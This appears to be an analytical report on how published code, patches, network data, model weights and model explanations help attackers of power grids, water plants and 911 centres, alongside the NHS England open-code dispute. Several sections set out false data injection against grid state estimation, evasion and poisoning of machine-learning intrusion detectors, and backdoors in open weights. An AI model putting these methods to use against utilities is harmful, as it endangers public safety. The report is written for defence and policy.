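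People in Vermont could still call 911 throughout the outage, but it will probably be long because the state doesn't plan to restore Valcour fully. Solsaa (2026), in *State extends contract for dispatch and records system*, reports that staff are extracting Valcour's data and setting up a temporary replacement. CrossWind has extended the state's five-year, $5.3 million contract from December 6 to February 10 at no extra cost. Officials aim to have the temporary system by the end of the year and train people on it in January, so some agencies may spend six weeks or more without a full digital system.

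The city of Chicago said its 911 outage was an ordinary phone failure and ruled out both a malicious actor and a cybersecurity problem. The best available account is from a small local outlet, Focal News' *Chicago 911 Phone Outage Leaves Hundreds of Calls Unanswered* (2026). Police and fire officials received an internal alert that the center was getting no incoming calls and that they should use the radio. Some people walked into police and fire stations to ask for help.

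The phone failure came two weeks before Chicago was due to replace its 30-year-old dispatch system. Dispatchers said they hadn't had enough training on the new one, and a retired police official predicted it would have trouble matching calls to addresses. The city and its contractor said they had dealt with the technical concerns. Officials also said neither system was involved in the phone failure.

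No published account describes AI as a target, tool or cause in any of the four outages. The investigations in Suisun City and Vermont could still find that an attacker used AI. Chicago's explanation of its outage makes AI involvement unlikely.

### How long an outage is tolerable

Emergency planners often set a limit on how long an organization can do without a system. A dispatch center can't have a single limit, because the time it can manage without a system depends on what has failed and how busy the center is.

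Emergency call centers can't tolerate losing their phones for even a short time. Chicago's center gets nearly 4,000 calls a day, or about 250 in an average 90 minutes. If each call on the backup line took two minutes (a figure assumed for illustration), the line could handle 45 of them. Some of the people behind the other 205 calls would have tried again or gone to a fire station, so fewer than 205 people would have gone without help. Nobody knows how many people gave up, or what happened to them. In Oakland, calls could not be routed anywhere for 75 minutes.

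A center can do without CAD for much longer. Vermont's agencies have managed for weeks, and Brattleboro's police chief told Solsaa that the outage doesn't slow the response. But officers know less about the situation and the people involved, which can put them at greater risk. They may not learn, for example, that someone at the address threatened an officer last month. This is one chief's judgment, and Brattleboro is a small town. The sheriff of Windham County, where dispatchers used paper, radio and phone, called those methods less efficient.

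The loss of efficiency matters most on a busy night. If writing on cards and looking up streets by hand adds a minute to each two-minute call, the center with ten call-takers in the earlier example can handle 200 calls an hour instead of 300.

| Calls per hour | With CAD | On paper |
|---|---|---|
| 150, a quiet evening | No lasting queue | No lasting queue |
| 250, a storm | No lasting queue | The queue grows by 50 callers an hour |

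After two hours of the storm, 100 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait half an hour unless others hang up. The same center could work on paper for a month of quiet evenings without obvious harm, so a manager who judged the fallback by those evenings would greatly overestimate it.

Radio depends on people too. If units no longer appear on a screen, dispatchers have to ask each crew where it is, and only one person can speak on a channel at a time. Radio can also have security flaws, some of them in ciphers that the designers kept secret. Paper records pile up, and someone eventually has to type them in. In Vermont, both police and court staff have had to use backup processes.

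Suisun City and Oakland both rerouted their 911 calls, although the survey report that Police1 quotes says there is "No reroute" in 911. Suisun City's calls were a small addition for a county center. But Oakland has more than 400,000 residents, and even after moving its own dispatchers to other centers, it had to limit its response to the most urgent calls. Someone reporting a burglary could get through and still not get an officer. Chicago would have even more trouble finding a neighboring center with room for its calls.

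When officials say that 911 is "operational", they may mean only that someone answers the phone. Cloud-based AI is unlikely to help in an outage like Oakland's, because it would lose its connection at the same time as the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system.

### Staff shortages, and the case against relying on AI

The best argument for AI is that many callers already wait too long. Barmann notes that after Oakland upgraded its dispatch system in 2024, staff were answering about half of calls within 15 seconds, while California's standard is 90%. It is therefore often fairer to compare an AI assistant with waiting on hold than with a call-taker who picks up at once. An assistant that handles noise complaints and lost property can also free more staff to answer 911 calls.

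In the survey, 74% of the centers had open positions, down from 82% a year earlier, and 22% of new trainees failed. Nearly 70% of the call-takers and dispatchers felt stressed before every shift. Some centers also use AI to look after their staff. In North Central Texas, supervisors have tested software that flags when a staff member has handled several tragic calls in a row.

AI can also help callers who speak little English, and some translation services support American Sign Language. If nobody at the center speaks the caller's language, an imperfect translation within seconds may be much better than a good interpreter several minutes later. The center can reduce the risk from translation errors by also bringing in an interpreter and correcting the record once they join.

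NENA, a 911 association, and Carbyne, which sells AI tools to 911 centers, published the survey. Carbyne has an obvious interest in the finding that 86% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with AI assisting in call-taking. But only 4% of centers had automated call screening, so in 2025 there was little experience of how it performs across many centers.

In October 2026, a union representing workers at the 911 center in Onondaga County, New York, sued to stop the county from using AI software to answer certain non-emergency calls, according to *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls* (Moss, 2026). The suit challenges only this use of AI in emergency work. The trade site that carried the story tagged it with civil service law, so the dispute may be partly about whether software can take over public employees' work. The union has good reason to protect its members'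 jobs, but its members may still be right about the risks, and they would have to take the calls back if the software failed.

CISA also warns about privacy, since an outside company may process what callers say, which can include medical details or the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. It advises centers to find out how data move through their systems, limit access and cover these risks in their continuity plans.

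The staffing argument also conflicts with the need for a fallback. The survey report predicts that AI will lower the skill new hires need and shorten their training, which would help centers fill vacancies. But working with paper, radio and a street map takes more skill than using the software, and a call-taker who has always had AI suggestions may be slow without them. Centers that lower their skill requirements would have to keep training people to work without AI, which would use up some of the time AI saves.

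## What published code, patches, models and network data tell an attacker

The attackers in the Siemens campaign used AI to write their scripts from public information about the controllers. Public information spares an attacker some wrong guesses, which can crash a device or trigger an alarm, but it doesn't let anyone into a plant. Five kinds of publication matter for utilities and emergency centers.

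| Publication | What the attacker no longer has to guess | How the attacker could find out anyway | What the operator can change afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | How the software handles each message | Buy the same device and analyze the program on it | Little, until the supplier releases a new version |
| Patch or security advisory | Where one particular flaw is | Search for the flaw from scratch | Install the patch, or cut off access to the device |
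| Site data, such as network diagrams and settings | What equipment a site has and how it connects | Break in, or work it out from measurements | Passwords within hours, power lines and pipes hardly ever |
| Model weights (the numbers that training adjusted) | How the model responds to any input | Send the model many inputs and train a copy on its answers | Retrain or replace the model, though the new one may share the weakness |
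| Explanations of a model's decisions | Which inputs matter most to the model | Vary the inputs and watch the output | Limit who sees future explanations, or retrain the model |

Site data can make the other four more useful. A published flaw in one model of PLC is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know which plants use that model. US law restricts the release of some grid data, but useful details also appear in purchase notices, job advertisements and suppliers' success stories. The AI inventories that New York's utilities have to file would be as useful to an attacker as to the regulator if they leaked.

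Source code is the text of a program as its developers wrote it. With the chlorine PLC's source code, an attacker could check every place where the software accepts a message and find one that doesn't require a password. Without it, the attacker could buy a second-hand PLC and analyze its program, which takes more time and skill. Neither method reveals the PLC's network address or whether an outsider can reach it. Defenders can search the same code for flaws, so its value to attackers doesn't settle whether suppliers should keep it closed.

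### How a patch points to a flaw

A patch contains less information than the source code, but it can be more useful to an attacker with little time. Suppose a programmable logic controller runs 500,000 lines of code, and a patch adds a missing password check. Someone who compares the old and new versions finds perhaps 20 changed lines and can see that the old version lacks the check. The attacker still has to work out how to send a message that reaches that part of the program, but no longer has to search the rest of the code for the flaw. The comparison also works on compiled programs, so keeping the source code secret doesn't prevent it.

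Some suppliers release patches without mentioning the security flaws they fix. This probably slows down operators more than attackers. An attacker can still find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, while a plant manager who reads "stability improvements" has no reason to schedule an early outage to install the patch.

The operators who gain from a patch aren't always the ones who bear the risk of publishing it. Suppose that attackers don't know about the PLC's flaw, and that the chance of someone finding it and using it against a given plant is 0.001% per day. Once an exploit exists, 12 days after the patch, the chance rises to 0.1% per day. (Both figures are invented.)

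| Plant | Nobody publishes anything for ten years | The supplier publishes a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the patch after 10 days | 3.6% | 0.01% |
| Installs the patch after 187 days | 3.6% | 16% |
| Blocks most remote access at once, installs the patch after 187 days | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The patch nearly eliminates the first plant's risk and more than quadruples the second's. A slow operator may still want to know about the flaw, as the third plant shows. Few plants would cut off remote access without a reason, and the advisory gives them one. By cutting it off, the third plant reduces its risk below the 3.6% it would have faced if it had never heard of the flaw.

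Keeping a flaw secret protects nobody if attackers already know about it, as they did for nearly a quarter of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list. If the chance of a successful attack is 0.1% per day, a plant that never learns of the flaw has a 97% chance of being successfully attacked within ten years.

### Coordinated disclosure when customers need months

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the supplier privately and publishes it once a fix exists or a deadline, commonly 90 days, has passed. The private period gives the supplier time to fix the flaw before attackers learn about it, and the deadline prevents the supplier from leaving it in place indefinitely without customers knowing.

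The 90-day deadline applies only to the supplier's work and makes no allowance for the time customers need to install a patch. The chlorine PLC's supplier released its patch 79 days after the researcher's report, and the plant installed it 187 days after that. By the usual standard this disclosure went well, yet the plant was still open to attack for most of the summer.

It is hard to keep a flaw secret until most plants have installed the patch, because anyone who receives the patch can compare it with the old version and see what changed. If 500 water companies get the patch early and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, there is a 39% chance that at least one does.

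Somebody else may also find the flaw in the meantime. If the chance of that is 0.1% per day, it is 17% over the extra 187 days. If AI tools make discovery ten times as likely each day, it is 85%. These numbers are also invented, but it is fairly clear that long secrecy protects operators less as AI gets better at finding flaws. AI also makes it harder for suppliers to meet the deadline, because it can find flaws faster than maintainers fix them, as Anthropic's count showed. If the deadline passes without a fix, attackers learn about the flaw from its publication while operators have nothing to install.

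Suppliers and researchers can ease this dilemma in three ways. The supplier can describe a compensating control in the advisory, so that a plant can act the same day. The researcher can publish the existence of the flaw first and the technical details some months later, which helps most when the patch is hard to analyze. The supplier can also warn the operators with the most to lose a few days ahead, though the warning could leak. None of these measures keeps a plant safe for 187 days, so for equipment that takes that long to patch, the compensating control is the most important part of the advisory.

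### False data that fits the grid

The power grid is the clearest example of the value of site data, because researchers have worked out exactly what an attacker needs to know. Operators can't measure everything on the grid, and some meters are always slightly wrong, so software combines the readings into a best estimate of the grid's condition, a process called state estimation. Operators use this estimate to judge, for example, whether the grid could survive the loss of a generator.

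Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found a way to corrupt this estimate without setting off the check for faulty meters. In the simplified model they used, the readings follow the equation

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the unknown state of the grid, and *e* is the meters' small errors. *H* is a table of numbers used to calculate the expected readings for any state. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties, so someone with a network diagram and line data has most of what they need to calculate *H*.

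The software calculates the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the difference between the actual readings and the ones the estimate implies. If the residual is too large, the software flags a meter error.

Suppose two meters measure the same flow and both read 10. The best estimate is their average, and the alarm goes off if the overall residual exceeds 0.5.

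| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 | Passes |
| 12 and 12 | 12 | 0 and 0 | Passes |
| 12 and 10 | 11 | +1 and −1 | Alarm |

The check tests only whether the meter readings agree with each other, so an attacker who adds 2 to both readings shifts the estimate by 2 without setting off the alarm. Adding 2 to only one reading sets it off.

The same thing works on a grid of any size. The attacker picks an error *c* and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. Because *Hc* is exactly how the readings would change if the true state had moved by *c*, the best estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*. The new residual is

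(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the old residual. If the readings passed before the attack, they pass afterward, however large *c* is.

*H* looks trivial when the two meters are identical. Suppose the second meter is on a branch that always carries half of the flow, so the true readings are 10 and 5. An attacker who doesn't know this and adds 2 to both gets 12 and 7. The best-fit flow is 12.4, which implies readings of 12.4 and 6.2, and the overall residual of about 0.9 sets off the alarm. An attacker who knows *H* adds 2 to the first reading and 1 to the second, and the resulting 12 and 6 pass.

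In the longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) tested the attack on standard model grids. In the largest, with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, an attacker needed to control only 10 meters in most cases to put a chosen error into one part of the estimate. They also showed that an attacker who controls more meters than the number of spare meters (total meters minus unknowns) can always construct some undetectable attack. The two-meter example has one spare meter, so the attacker needs both.

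Liu and colleagues acknowledged several practical difficulties. The grid's layout changes whenever a line fails or goes out for maintenance, and normally only the control center has the current version. A year-old diagram shows the permanent lines but not which of them are switched off today. The attacker also has to tamper with the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or alter their data on the way to the control center. Experienced operators may notice something odd. The simplified model becomes less accurate on large grids, where the same attack may have less effect.

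### Learning the network from its own readings

An attacker may not need the diagram. In the second example, anyone who watched the two meters for a week would have seen readings of 8 and 4, then 12 and 6, then 9 and 4.5. The second reading is always half the first, which is all the attacker needed to know about *H*.

*Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) applied this idea to whole grids. It compared three attackers: one who knew *H*, one who had seen 1,000 past sets of readings from every meter, and one who had seen 1,000 sets from only some of the meters. All three distorted the estimate by nearly the same amount. On a model grid with 118 connection points, the third attacker needed readings from only about 2% of the meters. That attack targeted a small part of the grid, so the result doesn't mean that 2% of the readings reveal the rest.

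*From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) works out the minimum an attacker has to know to construct every undetectable attack, assuming one flow reading per line. That minimum is information about the grid's loops. For example, if three identical lines connect A, B and C in a triangle, and 10 units flow from A to B and 5 from B to C, then 15 must flow from A to C. Changing only one reading breaks this sum, but an attacker who adds 3 to both the A-to-B and A-to-C readings gets 13, 5 and 18, which still add up.

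The attacker needs to know which lines form loops and how the lines in each loop compare electrically, but not the lines' absolute values. The attacker also doesn't need data about any line outside a loop, because no sum checks that line's reading. Different layouts can have the same loops, and the attacker doesn't need to tell them apart. A utility could therefore keep much of its network data secret without hiding anything this attack requires.

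Li and colleagues then measured how much of this loop structure an attacker could recover on the 118-point grid from 186 past sets of readings with random errors of up to 10% added.

| What the attacker has | Average match with the true structure at 10% error |
|---|---|
| Past readings and the network layout | Nearly 100% |
| Past readings only, with the new method | About 91% |
| Past readings only, with four older methods | 84.5% to 87.3% |

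When the readings had errors of up to about 6%, an attacker who had only the readings recovered more than 99% of the structure, so publishing the layout would have added less than one percentage point. With noisier readings, it would have added about nine points. These percentages measure how much of the structure the attacker recovered, not how often an attack succeeds. An attacker with a 91% match can probably get small changes past the check, but larger ones are more likely to set off the alarm.

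Those results use the simplified model, which ignores some of the behavior of alternating current. In the full model, Li and colleagues could construct attacks only when they gave the attacker the network layout, and they describe learning the layout from line flows alone as an unsolved problem. This is the best evidence that keeping the layout secret still provides some protection.

It isn't complete protection, though. *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information* (2021) reports that, in the full model of a small grid with 14 connection points, an attacker without the layout matched one with full knowledge. Li and colleagues say that method needs voltage readings as well as line flows, which may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues' attacks also worked when tested against software that used the full model.

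These studies suggest that utilities should guard the readings at least as carefully as the diagram. Kim and colleagues recommend encrypting measurement data and limiting who can see them. That may be difficult when the readings also go to an AI supplier's cloud, because a forecasting or anomaly-detection service collects the same kind of historical data that these attackers used.

A utility can also deliberately change the network so that what the attacker learned goes out of date, for instance with devices that adjust how easily current flows through a line. Li and colleagues point out that this works only if the change affects the loops or the comparisons within them. Some changes alter the diagram but leave all of the attacker's knowledge valid.

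### Meters the attacker cannot change

Another defense, protecting meters from tampering, doesn't depend on secrecy. Suppose the attacker knows everything about the two-meter system with readings of 10 and 5 but can't alter the second meter. Raising the first reading to 12 gives 12 and 5, which sets off the alarm. One protected meter is enough here because the system has only one unknown.

*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* generalizes this. In the simplified model, a utility can detect every attack of this kind if and only if it protects a set of "basic measurements", a smallest set of readings that is enough to determine the whole state. When such a set is protected, even an attacker with the full network diagram can't find false data that would go undetected.

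The main obstacle is the number of meters. The 118-point grid has 117 unknowns in the simplified model, so the utility has to protect at least 117 meters. Kim and colleagues assumed a meter at every connection point and at both ends of every line, about 490 in all, so the utility would have to protect roughly a quarter of its meters. Each of these needs to sign its data cryptographically as well as be physically protected, because an attacker can alter a reading on its way to the control center. Many older devices can't sign their data.

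A utility that can't afford all of this at once has to choose where to start. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) proposes fast methods for choosing which meters to protect and where to place secure phasor measurement units, sensors that directly measure the timing of the voltage. Partial protection can force an attacker to take over more meters, though it doesn't rule out an attack.

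The software also needs to be told which meters are trustworthy. In the first two-meter example, readings of 12 and 10 show that something is wrong but not which meter is at fault. If the software discards the correct reading of 10, only the false 12 remains, with nothing to contradict it. In what Kim and colleagues call a framing attack, the attacker deliberately sets off the alarm in a way that makes good meters look faulty. In one scenario on the 14-point grid, an attacker needed to control 14 meters to stay undetected, but only seven to frame the other seven. A utility that pays for protected meters should therefore make sure that its software never discards their readings automatically.

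### Full and limited knowledge of a trained model

A trained model's weights play much the same role as *H*. An attacker who has them can run the model on a private computer, calculate how much each input affects the output, and try as many false inputs as necessary without the utility seeing any of it. Security researchers call this a white-box attack.

In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. For a model with 640 inputs, an attacker who has the weights can find how sensitive the output is to each input in a single calculation. Without the weights, the simplest method is to change one input at a time, which takes 641 queries, including one with no changes. If the model accepts one set of readings a minute, this takes nearly 11 hours, and a utility that keeps logs could notice any of the queries.

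An attacker without the model's weights can save time by training a copy on the model's answers and preparing the attack on the copy. False inputs that fool one model often fool another that does the same job. Copying also makes it less useful to keep the weights secret, just as past readings from a network make it less useful to keep the network diagram secret.

Attackers can do serious damage with limited knowledge. In Chao and colleagues' blackout simulation, an attacker with only black-box access to the forecasting model made the recovery plan fail in three of the four microgrids.

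*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, describes a white-box experiment on two models that look for attacks in an electrical substation's network traffic. The attacker knew everything about both models and changed two properties of the malicious messages. This cut the share of flooding attacks detected from about 95% to 0% for one model and 1% for the other.

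The same trick could also make an attack easier to detect. When the messages carried altered data, one model's detection rate fell from 89% to zero, but the other's rose from 89% to 100%. A utility that ran both models would have caught all of those messages and almost none of the flooding. The attacks by Chao and Sánchez Collado had different targets, so comparing them doesn't show how much having the weights helps an attacker. Measuring that would require attacking the same model with each kind of access.

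Publishing weights helps defenders less than publishing code does. CISA's *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source* warns that users who get a model's weights and training code, but not its training data, have limited ability to find or fix its flaws. A water company could run such a model for months without discovering a backdoor, because the weights don't reveal the trigger. An attacker needs only the weights, not the training data, to find an input that fools the model. CISA suggests that developers train models on public data, or in a way that outsiders can verify, so that others can check for backdoors.

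### Explanations that also help attackers

Operators are more likely to trust an alarm if they know the reason for it. Suppose the water plant's detector reports that it flagged a reading because chlorine fell by 0.3 milligrams per liter in ten minutes. The operator can check whether a pump stopped then. An attacker who reads the same message learns to lower the chlorine more slowly.

In the KIT thesis, Sánchez Collado argues that European rules requiring transparency for high-risk AI will put explanations in front of more people, including outside auditors and the companies that install the systems. Each additional person has an account that an attacker could take over.

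Explanation tools typically rank a model's inputs by how much they influenced a decision. In the substation experiment, such a ranking identified the two message properties to change. To test whether the ranking mattered, Sánchez Collado made the same change to each of the 15 possible pairs of properties. Changing the top-ranked pair reduced detection the most, which is fairly direct evidence that the ranking helps an attacker.

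A second experiment, on corrupted training data, gave a more mixed result. The model sorted electrical signals into 17 types, one normal and 16 disturbances. To make disturbances pass as normal, the attacker added noise to some of the 640 values that described each signal and then retrained the model. SHAP, LIME and LRP are three common explanation tools.

| How the attacker chose the values | Values altered | Accuracy afterward | Disturbances labeled normal |
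|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 98.2% | 26 |
| At random | 160 | 69.5% | 1,063 |
| Ranked highest by SHAP | 160 | 79.7% | 1,056 |
| Ranked highest by LRP | 160 | 47.8% | 189 |
| Ranked highest by LIME | 160 | 38.9% | 141 |
| Ranked highest by both SHAP and LRP | 43 | 97.1% | 276 |

For an attacker who only wants the model to miss as many disturbances as possible, choosing values at random worked as well as using SHAP and much better than using the other two tools. LIME was the best guide for an attacker who wants to make the model useless, because it cut accuracy far more than random choice did with the same number of values.

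The last row is the most worrying for a utility. Missed disturbances rose more than tenfold while overall accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, so a routine accuracy test might not reveal the attack. But the figure of 276 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 372. The thesis also gives no result for 43 values chosen at random, so the attack may be hard to detect partly because it alters fewer values, and not because explanations guided the choice. The table does not fully support the thesis's general conclusion that guided attacks do more with fewer changes.

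Both experiments also skip a difficult step by having the attacker change numbers in a data table. A real attacker has to send messages, or disturb signals, that produce those numbers and still do the intended harm. A message with an altered address, for example, may go to the wrong device. Sánchez Collado considers this step the main obstacle to turning an explanation into a working attack.

The thesis tested one defense, changing the controllers' apparent addresses at every connection so that the detector would rely on them less. One of the two models still classified 95% of ordinary traffic correctly, down from 99%, and the other stayed at 100%, but their accuracy against newly crafted false inputs was only 13% and 0%. Two other detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like without labeled examples of attacks, lost much of their accuracy even without an attack. The defense makes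 an old explanation of the model less useful, but an attacker who can study the model again can get around it.

Withholding explanations altogether would make it harder for a utility to find its detector's mistakes. For example, a detector might learn to treat every message from one part of the network as an attack because most of the attacks in the training data came from there. An attacker could exploit that mistake by working from somewhere else, so the utility needs to find it first. Sánchez Collado suggests research into selective disclosure, in which different people see different amounts of detail. At the water plant, the operator on shift could see the reason for each alarm, while the full ranking of inputs stays on a computer that auditors have to visit in person.

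## The argument for keeping the code closed

If source code shows an attacker where to look, and a water plant needs half a year to install a fix, the obvious response is to stop publishing the code. The full argument has five premises:

1. Public code makes flaws cheaper to find.
2. AI increases that advantage.
3. Operators of critical systems cannot fix flaws before attackers use them.
4. Closing the code denies it to attackers.
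5. Defenders lose less from closure than attackers do.

Therefore, owners should close the code. Premises 1 to 3 describe a danger, while 4 and 5 present closure as a good remedy for it. Someone can accept that the danger is real but reject the remedy, as at least one person close to the best-known recent case did.

### NHS England makes its repositories private

NHS England runs England's public health service, and people depend on its software for essential care, though the organization controls no pumps or breakers. *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (Digital Health News, 2026) quotes guidance that NHS England sent its staff on April 29, 2026. The guidance required all code repositories, the online folders where developers keep source code and its history, to be private by default from May 11. Teams had until May 6 to ask for an exception, which the Engineering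 Board would grant only for an "explicit and exceptional need".

The guidance gave premises 1 and 2 as its reason. It argued that public repositories raise the risk of disclosing code, design decisions and configuration details, particularly now that AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos can take in and reason about code on a large scale. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary and would last while NHS England assessed the impact of AI.

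An outside warning seems to have prompted the decision. HSJ (2026), a British health-management publication, reports that researchers with early access to Mythos had told NHS England about flaws in open-source software that the service uses. One of the researchers, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, who runs the nonprofit Software Stewardship Lab, thought the flaws could seriously affect services the public relies on, but said that restricting access to the code "will not improve security". He said the flaws were "not unique to the NHS". If that means they were in components that many organizations share, hiding NHS England's own code would not hide them.

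Mythos may also have sped up a change that was already under way. NHS England took down its open-source policy pages in December 2025 and called this a routine clean-up. A source told Digital Health News that the real reasons were security concerns and a lack of capacity to maintain open code (*NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*, 2025).

Saif Abed, a founding partner of the cybersecurity consultancy AbedGraham, supported the closure as "a sensible temporary step". He expected it to be followed by a published assessment of the threat that models like Mythos pose to the health service, and a funded plan to reduce that threat. The most prominent critic was Terence Eden, who had helped write the policies that NHS England was abandoning. In *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (Eden, 2026), he argues that a small group overreacted to a report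 of possible flaws. An open letter against the closure had 74 signatures when Digital Health News first reported on it, and a petition had passed 2,000 by the middle of May.

Counts from mid-May of the repositories NHS England initially closed range from nearly 200 to more than 850, according to OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest post by two open-source advocates. Writing in September, they also complained that NHS England had published no threat model, so Abed's first condition apparently remained unmet.

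The temporary measure is still in force. Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, found no sign of a reversal by November 23. At least 152 more repositories had vanished from four NHS-related organizations since the start of September, and about a third of the total had gone since May. They include code for vaccination and screening services and for health statistics. (Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, or FSFE, which campaigns for open public code. Some repositories may have moved or closed for ordinary reasons.)

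Other parts of the government have published their code. In September, Britain's housing ministry released the code it uses to manage data on homes for Ukrainian refugees. Stevens (2026) explains in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source* that reuse by other departments saves public money, but that some code may still need to stay private for security.

### The government's rule for exceptions

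On May 14, three days after NHS England's deadline, the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) and its parent department published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The guidance never mentions NHS England, but it rejects closure as a general response to AI. Public bodies should keep code open by default and close it only as an exception. Whoever wants an exception has to write a short threat model that answers three questions:

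- Who is the attacker?
- What does publication add to what the attacker could do anyway?
- What is the realistic path from there to harm?

The exception for closed code should be narrow and have an end date, and somebody must reapprove it periodically. Each system with public code also needs a named owner, a contact for people who find flaws, automatic scanning and agreed deadlines for patches. Repositories should never contain passwords or keys, or details such as internal network addresses or security thresholds where these would make an attack materially easier.

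GDS accepts much of the case for premises 1 and 2. It agrees that source code reduces an attacker's uncertainty and speeds up the search for flaws, and that AI may increase this advantage. But it disputes the size of the advantage, calling it "usually incremental" compared with the flaws themselves and the speed of repair.

GDS offers little evidence for that judgment. It cites user research without giving figures, and AISI's tests of what recent models can do. A direct test would compare how many flaws the same AI model finds in the same programs with and without the source code. Anthropic's thousands of findings in open-source software show that AI can search public code cheaply, but not how many of those flaws it would have found without the source.

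If AI models become nearly as good at reading compiled programs (the versions that computers run) as they are at reading source code, publishing the source will give an attacker little extra help against equipment that the attacker can buy and take apart.

A dispatch center's software, by contrast, may run entirely on the supplier's servers. If it does, an outsider can only send it inputs and observe the results, and would learn much more from the source code than the owner of a second-hand PLC would. GDS's phrase "usually incremental" is therefore probably right for most equipment on sale but may be wrong for some online services.

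### Operators who cannot patch in time

Slow repair makes the argument for closure stronger in utilities than in the health service, because a known flaw can stay open for months.

GDS answers that keeping code private is no substitute for being able to patch it, and that owners should repair or retire systems they can't maintain safely. This is good advice for a neglected website, where slow patching usually means that nobody has the job of doing it. It is less useful for a plant that delays a patch because chlorine dosing has to stop during the restart, and that can't retire the town's only chlorine controller.

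Still, the plant has better options than hiding the code. In the earlier example, blocking most remote access cut the chance of a successful attack over 175 days from 16% to 1.7%. To match that, closing the code would have to cut the daily chance of success to a tenth of its original level. If it cut the daily chance by a quarter (a generous reading of "incremental"), the 175-day risk would fall only to about 12%. That reduction is worth having if closing the code has no drawbacks, but relying on it would be a poor choice.

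### Kerckhoffs's principle and Swire's model

Engineers argued about secret designs long before software existed. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. If thousands of soldiers use a cipher machine, the enemy will sooner or later obtain one. The army can't easily replace all the machines, but it can replace a stolen key within hours.

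Kerckhoffs's principle requires a water plant's PLC to stay secure even if attackers have seen its code, as long as they don't have the password. The plant can change its password quickly, but the code is the same in every unit the supplier has sold. The principle doesn't require anyone to publish the code, and it offers little guidance on programs with unknown flaws, which may be insecure even with an excellent password. Keeping the code secret can still add a second layer of protection.

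Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to work out when that layer does more good than harm. His *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The table uses his labels.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

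A substation's network settings belong under "military and intelligence", since outsiders can do little to improve them and attackers could use them. A newly discovered flaw with no patch belongs under "information sharing", because affected operators need to know about it before everyone else does.

Swire also explains why secrecy tends to fail sooner in software than in the physical world. A hidden camera may catch the first burglar, but others then learn to avoid it. How long a secret lasts depends on how often people attack, how much they learn each time, whether they tell each other, and whether the defender can change the defense between attacks. Attackers can test a copy of a program thousands of times in private with little effort. They get far fewer tries at a particular substation, so its layout can stay secret for longer. Automated tools help attackers uncover any secret they can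 probe remotely sooner.

Disclosure helps a plant's defenders less when the plant can't install a fix until spring. This moves source code from "open source" toward "military and intelligence" in Swire's table. The move is only partial, because an operator who learns of a flaw can still cut off access to the device.

### Anderson's equality

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, found in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under ideal conditions, opening the code helps attackers and defenders equally, so the system is exactly as secure as it would be with closed code.

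The argument starts from how people find flaws in large programs. Testers find the easy ones early, so each further year of testing turns up fewer. For a program with a great many flaws, the rate at which new ones appear falls roughly as

*K* / *t*

where *t* is the amount of testing so far and *K* is a constant for the program. Now suppose that source code lets everyone search λ times as fast.

- With closed code, defenders have done *t* years of testing and removed what they found. Attackers find the remaining flaws at a rate of *K*/*t*.
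- With open code, the defenders' testing is worth λ*t* years, so fewer flaws remain. Attackers also search λ times as fast, and they find flaws at a rate of λ × *K*/(λ*t*), which is again *K*/*t*.

Anderson didn't think real systems meet the ideal conditions, and he used the result to move the discussion to how they depart from them. One departure is obvious in a utility, where a flaw that defenders have found and fixed stays in the PLC until the plant installs the fix.

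The same formula shows when this matters. Let *K* be 10, and let source code make the search four times as fast. (Both numbers are invented, and "testing" counts only if its fixes have reached the PLC.)

| History of the PLC's code | Years of testing, or the equivalent | Attackers' search speed | New flaws attackers find per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed for ten years | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Open for ten years | 40 | 4 | 1 |
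| Closed for ten years, published today | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Open for ten years, AI has just doubled the advantage of having the source | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Open for ten years, made private today, attackers have no copy | 40 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Open for ten years, made private today, attackers have a copy | 40 | 4 | 1 |

A steady delay in patching makes plants with open code and plants with closed code less safe by the same amount. If every fix takes a year to reach the plant, attackers find about 1.1 flaws a year whether the code has always been open or always been closed.

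If a supplier publishes code that has been closed for ten years, attackers immediately search four times as fast, but the defenders' extra work has not yet reached any device. Where plants install fixes promptly, the rate falls from 4 to about 2.9 after a year. Where they install none, the defenders' discoveries do not lower it. Suppliers of equipment that is hard to patch should therefore open the code before they ship it, when corrections are still easy to make. Publishing the code of a controller that has been running for ten years is much riskier.

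AI can cause a similar jump only to the extent that premise 2 is true. If AI speeds up searches equally with and without source code, open and closed systems both become less safe and the balance between them stays the same. The rate doubles for open code alone only if AI doubles the *advantage* of having the source.

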